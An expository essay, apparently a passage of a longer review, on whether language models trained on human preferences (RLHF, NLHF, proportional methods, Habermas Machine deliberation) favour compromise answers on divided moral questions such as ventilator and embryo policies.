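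In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. For each dilemma, they sampled a model as many times as there were human judgements, about 32 on average. The models' verdicts matched people's well when people agreed. When people split nearly evenly, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the best models differed from the human share by 34 percentage points on average, because even these models often gave the same verdict in almost every sample for a dilemma. The models also drew on a narrower range of values in their reasons. Their ten most common values, such as autonomy and care, made up 82% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35% for the ten most common human values.

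An assistant's usual answer can differ from the most popular answer among people. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) described two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom had damaged their health by drinking, smoking or taking drugs. Of the human participants, 68% gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit, about 29% preferred to decide at random, and 3% chose the patient with the habit. A random dictatorship over these people would give answers in those proportions, and plurality voting would always favour the patient without the habit. Most of the 19 model configurations fit neither pattern, because they chose to decide at random nearly every time.

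That seems to contradict the earlier kidney study, in which models avoided the coin flip. Hosseini and colleagues checked that the wording of the random option did not explain the difference, and they attribute it to the scenario. The two patients differed only in their past behaviour, and the models rated it unfair to decide on that basis. In their written reasoning, many first accepted that the patient was responsible, then set this aside to treat the patients equally.

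A random decision gives each patient an even chance, which in a sense puts it between the two, but it isn't a compromise option as defined here because 29% of people chose it. A lottery over first choices could therefore select it, though how often the models chose it is harder to explain with a lottery. One possible explanation is that the relevant text comes largely from medical ethics, where equal treatment has more support than among the general public. Another is that later training strengthened a preference for equal chances.

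### Differences between models

If each assistant has one fixed answer, much of the remaining variety in answers may come from differences between assistants. Chandak and colleagues found that different models prioritized values such as patients' autonomy and avoiding harm quite differently. Choosing a model at random might then look more like a random dictatorship than sampling one model many times would.

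Combining answers from several models narrows the gap with human answers only a little. When Russo and colleagues combined answers from all their models, the average gap between the model and human shares was 22 percentage points, compared with 25 for the best single models. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that leading models agreed with each other more than human annotators did about which moral principles supported a judgement.

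Researchers disagree about how general this uniformity is. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models repeat themselves and resemble each other when they answer open-ended prompts. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the first paper had no human answers for comparison, so the prompts might explain some of the similarity. Its own test, with 50 answers from each of 15 models, found more than two groups of answers on all 12 topics. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), which includes human answers, tested 23 models in 13 languages. It found that each model's answers were more alike than people's, and that switching models added more variety than resampling the same model. Most of the prompts in these papers are not moral questions, so the kidney and clinical studies are better evidence here.

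### When a middle answer is available

Most of the moral studies offer two options, or two options and a coin toss. A model can't choose a compromise that isn't on the list, so these studies show how concentrated its answers are but not whether it would choose a compromise if offered one.

*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It added two options to each dilemma, a compromise between the original choices and an alternative that reframed the problem. Models agreed with people much more often when people chose one of the new options than when they chose one of the original two, mainly because models and people both chose the compromise. So models will pick a compromise when it is listed as an option. But the people who picked it were naming their first choice, so a random dictatorship could also have selected it.

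Assistants also favour the middle of a scale. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) compared models with human respondents on survey questions. People gave one of the most extreme answers 27% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini did so only 2.4% of the time. Every model used the midpoint at least as often as people did. A random dictatorship over the respondents would have kept the extreme answers at 27%, so these models' answers did not follow that pattern.

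Some middle answers, however, are noncommittal and so aren't compromises. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "depends" or "equal preference" when stating their preferences between values, and they did so between 48% and 100% of the time. A hospital can't use "it depends" as a policy for allocating its last ventilator. A midpoint on a scale may also be noncommittal, whereas the points system and the 14-day limit are definite positions that require each side to give something up.

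### What a direct test would need

A direct test would start with a question on which people have different first choices but the same second choice. Researchers would have to collect full rankings, because in a survey of first choices, a compromise that everyone ranks second gets no votes, just like an option that everyone ranks last.

Dickerson and colleagues used nearly the right kind of data. In one part of their study, 289 people compared all 28 pairs of eight patient profiles, which is enough to rank the profiles if a person's choices are consistent. But one profile, a young patient who rarely drinks and has no other major health problems, is better than the rest on every attribute, so the question doesn't divide people into groups with different favourites.

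The researchers would then sample a base model many times at a temperature of 1, using several neutral wordings of the question. If the points system never appeared in 300 answers, its probability would very likely be below 1%, because an option with a 1% chance would be missing from 300 answers only 5% of the time. Ruling out a probability of 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 answers.

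They would also need a rule, fixed in advance, for telling the points system from similar policies. In the study by Grief-Albert and colleagues, the model's sorting of the answers matched an expert's only moderately well.

If M did appear, it might come from committee reports in the training text or from a blend of authors who each wanted something else. Researchers could search for such reports where a model's training text is public. A cleaner test would repeat Andreas's toy experiment with three types of invented author, who argue for S, Y and L respectively and mention in passing what they think of M. All of them would call M the next best policy in one version of the text and the worst in another. A model that works as a random dictatorship over these authors would recommend S, Y and L equally often in both versions and would never recommend M.

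## Does training on human preferences move models towards compromise?

Training on human preferences can move a language model towards a compromise, because annotators who compare answers in pairs reveal more than their first choices. For example, a member of the survival camp will pick the points system over a pure lottery when shown both. But the training works by adjusting how often the model gives each answer, so it can't make a compromise more common if the model never recommends it.

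### Why reward learning favours broadly acceptable answers

The reward model in RLHF gives each answer x a score r(x). Developers usually assume that an annotator prefers x to y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))),

a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Developers then look for the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable.

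When annotators disagree, no set of scores fits all of them, so the fitting amounts to a voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, present a theorem that identifies the rule in an idealised case, where developers have unlimited comparisons and can give each answer whatever score fits best. The rewards then put the answers in the order of their Borda scores. (For this purpose, an answer's Borda score is its chance of winning a comparison with a randomly drawn candidate.)

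The proof is short. If the reward model predicts that an answer wins less often than it really does, raising the answer's score improves the fit. If it predicts too many wins, lowering the score improves the fit. With the best scores, each answer's predicted win rate therefore equals its actual win rate:

Borda(x) = the average of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(z)))) over randomly drawn candidates z.

The right-hand side depends on x only through r(x) and increases with r(x), so the answer with the higher Borda score always has the higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on ranking the players in a tournament.

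In the ventilator case, the points system, M, wins two thirds of its comparisons with other policies, while S, Y and L each win four ninths. The best-fitting scores are equal for S, Y and L, and higher by ln 2, or about 0.69, for M. From these scores, the formula correctly predicts that M beats each of the others two to one. With the two original embryo camps, though, having no limit still scores highest.

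Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda rule rewards broadly acceptable answers and penalises polarising ones. Maura-Rivero and colleagues object that this can fail to respect the majority. In their example, two people rank red > green > blue and three rank blue > red > green. Red gets seven Borda points, blue six and green two, so RLHF favours red although most of the group likes blue best. Someone who wants models to compromise might well be pleased with red, since it is nobody's last choice. Halpern and colleagues also mention an older complaint that the Borda rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

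Real reward models depart from the theorem in several ways. Many developers first reduce each comparison to a majority verdict, and the fitted scores then follow Copeland's rule, which counts pairwise victories. This doesn't affect M, which wins all three of its votes. A more serious problem is that a real reward model scores every possible answer with one set of parameters, so changing one answer's score changes others too. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and co-workers showing that a reward model that adds up weighted features of an answer can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second. A reward model that can get a unanimous preference wrong can also misjudge a compromise that two thirds of people prefer.

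The list of candidates also matters, because adding near-copies of an option can change the result under the Borda rule. In an election somebody has to add the copies deliberately, but a language model produces them all the time because it words the same position in many ways. One proposed remedy gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others, but developers then have to decide what counts as similar.

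### An answer that the base model never gives

Once developers have a reward model, they train the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from the base model it started as. The base is usually a pretrained model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is than the base to give an answer, averaged over the new model's answers.

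If the training finds the best possible trade-off, the result is

new probability of x ∝ base probability of x × e^(β·r(x)),

where β measures how strongly the training favours high rewards over staying close to the base. A base probability of zero stays at zero, because the penalty for ever giving such an answer would be infinite. If a base model really were a random dictatorship over the ventilator camps, no amount of RLHF would make it recommend the points system.

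Now suppose the base gives M a probability of 1% and each of the other policies 33%. To draw level, M needs e^(β·Δr) = 33, where Δr is its lead in reward. That means a β·Δr of about 3.5. Since M leads by 0.69, β has to be about 5. This is M's probability after training, for different starting points:

| M's probability in the base | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
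| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.3% | 9% | 99% |
| 1% | 2% | 24% | 91% | over 99.9% |

So Borda scores determine which answer's probability grows by the largest factor, but that answer may not end up the most likely. After light training, M's probability could have grown by a larger factor than any other policy's and still be low.

Real language models give every answer at least a tiny probability, so in theory enough training could always bring out the compromise. In practice, the training usually relies on answers sampled from the model itself. If M has a one-in-a-million chance, it will probably never appear among the samples, so the reward model won't get to score it. Annotators may never see it either, if the same model writes the answers they compare. This is easier to fix in supervised fine-tuning. The Value Drifts study found that a comparatively small set of example conversations could shift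 a model's positions a great deal, so a few examples that recommend a points system might make M likely enough to be sampled.

If the base model never produces a compromise, the same training makes the majority's answer more dominant. Suppose a base model outputs "no limit" 55% of the time and "ban" 45% of the time, in proportion to the two embryo camps, and never outputs a 14-day limit. Annotators from the same two camps compare these answers, and "no limit" gets a reward lead of ln(55/45), or about 0.2. At β = 10, its probability rises from 55% to 90%. Halpern and colleagues call this narrowing "preference collapse". The smaller camp loses most of the chance that the lottery gave it, and the model still never produces the compromise.

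### Training towards a maximal lottery

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains language models without rewards. It treats two versions of a model as players in a game. Both answer the same question, and the winner is the one whose answer a randomly chosen annotator prefers. The aim is a model that no rival beats more than half the time. Developers work towards this through self-play, training the model against opponents built from its earlier versions.

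For a single question with a fixed list of answers and no penalty, NLHF produces a maximal lottery, a distribution that no other beats in expected majority margin. It would therefore recommend M for the ventilator every time, and no limit in the original embryo case. In the colour example it picks blue, which is why Maura-Rivero and colleagues prefer it to RLHF.

Developers who use NLHF usually keep the penalty for straying from the base, so an answer that the base never gives stays at zero here too. For other answers, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to

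base probability of x × e^(W(x)/τ),

where W(x) is the chance that an annotator prefers x to an answer from the trained model, and τ is the weight of the penalty. In the ventilator case, W is one sixth higher for M than for S, Y or L, as long as those three have equal probabilities. If M starts at 1% and the others at 33%, it catches up with them only when τ is as low as about 1/21.

NLHF has a better worst-case guarantee than RLHF for total welfare. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang proved this in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), and Halpern and colleagues summarise the result. Distortion is again the best achievable welfare divided by what a method achieves. Each annotator values each answer between 0 and 1 and makes comparisons according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with a number η that measures how reliably they pick the answer they value more. When η is large:

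- The worst-case distortion of NLHF is about η/2, and no method that gets a single comparison from each annotator can do better.
- The worst-case distortion of RLHF without a penalty is at least about η, and at most some multiple of η².

So RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad. NLHF's guarantee still holds with the penalty, but only in comparison with models that are at least as close to the base as the trained model is. A model that recommends a compromise the base never gives is infinitely far from the base by this measure, so the comparison excludes it.

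### Aiming for each camp's share

Kim and colleagues object to both methods because they let a bare majority fully determine the output. If 50.1% of annotators prefer one of two answers, RLHF and NLHF without a penalty both give that answer every time, and a tiny shift in opinion would reverse the result. Kim and colleagues want each answer's probability to match the share of people who like it best. They measure success by α, the smallest ratio between the probability of a group's favourite and the group's share of the population, and random dictatorship achieves the maximum of 1.

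By this standard, ignoring compromises is ideal. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure uses only first choices, and they leave lower-ranked preferences to future work.

However, a developer who has only pairwise comparisons cannot implement random dictatorship, because the same comparisons can come from populations with different favourites, as the earlier example with reversed rankings showed. The comparisons still put an upper limit on each answer's first-choice support. If only a third of annotators prefer S to M, at most a third can rank S first. Kim and colleagues take the lowest share of votes each answer gets against any rival as its limit, then set the probabilities in proportion to these limits.

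For the ventilator policies, the limits are one third each for S, Y and L, and two thirds for M, because at least two thirds of the annotators prefer it to each of the others. The method therefore gives S, Y and L 20% each and M 40%. Although the method is designed to come as close as possible to random dictatorship, it gives the most probability to the option that random dictatorship never selects, because the comparisons don't rule out that two thirds of the annotators like M best.

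The method also has an adjustable setting, β (separate from the β in RLHF), which multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βu), where u is the answer's upper limit, and then rescales. Setting β to 0 changes nothing, and raising it moves probability to the answer with the highest limit, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one. Kim and colleagues prove that some trade-off is unavoidable, because no rule can always elect the Condorcet winner and also guarantee every group's favourite some fraction of its share.

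Applied to the two running examples, with no penalty for leaving the base, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Points system (ventilator) | 14-day limit (55% v 45%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 0 | 0 |
| RLHF | 100% | 0 |
| NLHF | 100% | 0 |
| Proportional method, β = 0 | 40% | 31% |
| Proportional method, β = 10 | 95% | 19% |

Of these methods, only the proportional one gives the 14-day limit any chance of being selected, and it does so by accident, without any information about how much the camps value the limit.

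In experiments, Kim and colleagues found the trade-off they expected between win rate and α. One test used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. A film recommended by RLHF beat a randomly chosen film in 77.8% of comparisons, and one recommended by NLHF did so in 77.1%, but α was 0 for both. The proportional method started with a win rate of 59.9% and an α of 0.49. As β increased, its win rate rose to that of RLHF and its α fell to 0.

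They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. On invented questions about favourite colours, with 1,000 simulated annotators, the win rate against the original model rose from 62% to 84% as β went from 0 to 1, while α fell from 0.09 to almost zero. On general instructions, where GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences and sorted the answers into groups, the trade-off was much weaker. When the groups differed in the style of answer they liked, for example, the win rate rose from 84% to 85% and α fell from 0.50 to 0.36. None of these tests involved moral questions or measured what happened to second choices.

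### When RLHF behaves like a random annotator

The Borda theorem seems to contradict the finding by Wojtowicz and colleagues that ordinary RLHF has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as picking an annotator at random for each query. If this makes RLHF a kind of random dictatorship, it is hard to see how it could also favour M.

Both results rest on the same equation: with the best-fitting scores, predicted choices match actual choices on average. In the Borda theorem, this equation determines which answer gets the highest score. Wojtowicz and colleagues use it to work out what happens when a model chooses between two answers with the probabilities that the scores imply, without further training to sharpen its preferences.

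Suppose such a model is asked about every pair of ventilator policies equally often. It picks M over S two thirds of the time, as a randomly drawn annotator would. It picks S over Y only half the time, because the two have equal scores, whereas an annotator would pick S with a probability of two thirds. The annotator would also favour Y over L and L over S by the same amount. Over this cycle, each person's gains and losses from the annotator's choices cancel out, so everyone's welfare is the same as it would be under the model's coin tosses. The match therefore holds on average across questions, but can fail on any one of them. It also depends on each person's utility being a weighted sum of features of the answer.

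M does well under this lottery because annotators choose between only two options at a time. Between M and Y, M is the first choice of both the survival and draw camps, so a random annotator picks it two thirds of the time. When all four policies are on the list, a random annotator never picks M, because everyone likes another policy better. Random dictatorship can exclude a compromise in this way only when there are at least three options.

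An open question to a chatbot has a huge number of possible answers. RLHF turns their scores into probabilities using the earlier formula, which does not reproduce a lottery over first choices. If the base model gave all four ventilator policies equal probability, M would have a 40% probability at β = 1, and more as β increased. The Borda theorem is a better guide here.

A developer might still want a random dictatorship over two-way choices, perhaps because it is strategyproof. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can have the same expected effect on everyone as training a separate model for each person and drawing one at random for each query, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes. They describe the single model's randomness as a form of compromise between people who disagree. The compromise is over each side's chances, as in Saunders's defence of lotteries,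 and any single answer still takes one side.

They also point out that a random dictatorship loses nearly all of the achievable welfare when a small group has a very strong preference and a large majority leans weakly the other way. Most draws then go against the people who care most. More generally, they note that the loss is large when the best outcome is a compromise unlike anything an individual would choose.

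The loss was limited on their four real datasets, and it was smaller where the average majority was larger. That is reassuring about these datasets, but it is little evidence about compromises that nobody ranks first, because people had chosen between two options at a time. Averages can also hide harm to individuals. Among the 2,387 people who compared chatbot answers, some would have been better off with a model that chose at random than with either RLHF or the random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to guarantee everyone a minimum level of welfare, though doing so lowers the average.

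### A model that drafts compromises for a vote

The methods so far choose among answers that somebody has already put forward. A language model can instead write possible compromises for people to vote on. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

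Participants worked in small groups, usually of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each wrote a short opinion in private. One language model drafted statements for the whole group, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. A simulated election then picked a winner. The group ranked several statements produced this way and criticised the one that came top. The system used the criticisms to write revised statements for another vote.

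The 2024 article mentions only that its voting rule keeps very similar statements from splitting the vote. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the Schulze rule and reports that each simulated election has 16 drafts and that the group itself ranks four winners, again under the Schulze rule. The rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise it compares chains of pairwise victories, where a chain is only as strong as its narrowest victory. It then elects an option whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest chain back.

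In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator and wrote a statement to compete with the machine's, earning a bonus for each one the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over mediators who had some training but were not professionals. In the main experiments, Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of the question, and this gap grew by about eight points. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read and rated each other's opinions did not move closer together.

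The statements also look like compromises. Tessler and colleagues placed each opinion and group statement on a scale between the two sides of its question, and 96% of the group statements fell within the range of the members' own opinions. On average, the minority made up 29% of a group and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement. After the criticisms, its weight rose to 0.36, which was more than its share of the group.

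According to *habermas machine*, a summary of the study on LessWrong, the winning statement in one session about compulsory voting mostly opposed compulsion but suggested that the government find other ways to raise turnout, which no participant had proposed. A lottery over the participants' own positions could not have produced that statement.

A rule that elects Condorcet winners would choose the majority's favourite in a group split three to two. It could still help minorities here because participants voted on drafts that a model had written to find common ground, rather than on their own opinions, so the most partisan positions were largely missing from the start. In a follow-up essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly groups endorsed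 the statements. They also warn that in much larger groups, aiming for endorsement could produce short, bland statements.

Chooi and colleagues think that protection for minorities should not depend on which drafts happen to come up. They propose choosing a statement from the proportional veto core, an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin. A group that makes up a share q of the people can block a statement if all its members prefer more than a share 1 − q of the possible statements to it. The core is the set of statements that no group can block.

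This rule can select the 14-day limit even though one camp has a majority. Suppose a model drafts each of the three embryo policies equally often. The 45% who want a ban can block having no limit, because they prefer two thirds of the drafts to it, more than the 55% they need. The other camp can block the ban in the same way. Neither camp can block the 14-day limit, because each prefers only a third of the drafts to it, so it is the only policy left.

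However, the result depends on how often the model drafts each policy. If only 1% of its drafts propose the 14-day limit and the rest are split evenly between the extremes, the larger camp prefers 49.5% of the drafts to the limit, and it needs only 45% to block it. The smaller camp can no longer block the no-limit policy, which becomes the only policy in the core. As with RLHF, a model that rarely suggests a compromise undermines a method that would otherwise favour it. Chooi and colleagues say the developer must carefully choose a source of drafts that voters find broadly acceptable. In their tests on simulated preferences, statements that a language model wrote to find common ground usually came close to the core, but did much worse when the model had a poor picture of the population.

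A newer system removes people from most of the process. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an AI agent interviews its user, then writes and ranks statements on the user's behalf. The Schulze rule again picks the winner, and users can correct what their agents have said. Opinions that agents wrote without a fresh interview on the topic resembled each other more than those written after one. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. If the agents share a model's habits, their agreement may not be a compromise between their users.

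Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a joint statement, using language models as judges. No method was best at both representing the participants and giving a policymaker something definite to act on. The points system has the same problem until someone assigns the points.

### What developers ask of models

Annotators' preferences are only one influence on how an assistant handles a moral dispute. Developers also publish guidelines for their models and use them in training.

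Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should describe the significant views fairly when people disagree, and generally should not take a stance of their own on moral questions. The exception is violations of fundamental human rights, which models should not present as open questions.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models has similar defaults. Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on the most divisive political issues. But where ethical traditions disagree, Claude should also especially emphasize the strands that value cooperation and compromise, and ways of living together that a wide range of people could accept.

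A model that follows either document would not answer the ventilator question as a randomly drawn author would. If asked for its opinion, it would probably set out the cases for S, Y and L, which presents every view but leaves the hospital without a policy. If the hospital asked it to draft one policy for a divided staff, Anthropic's emphasis on broad acceptability would favour something like the points system, even if nobody on the staff ranked it first.
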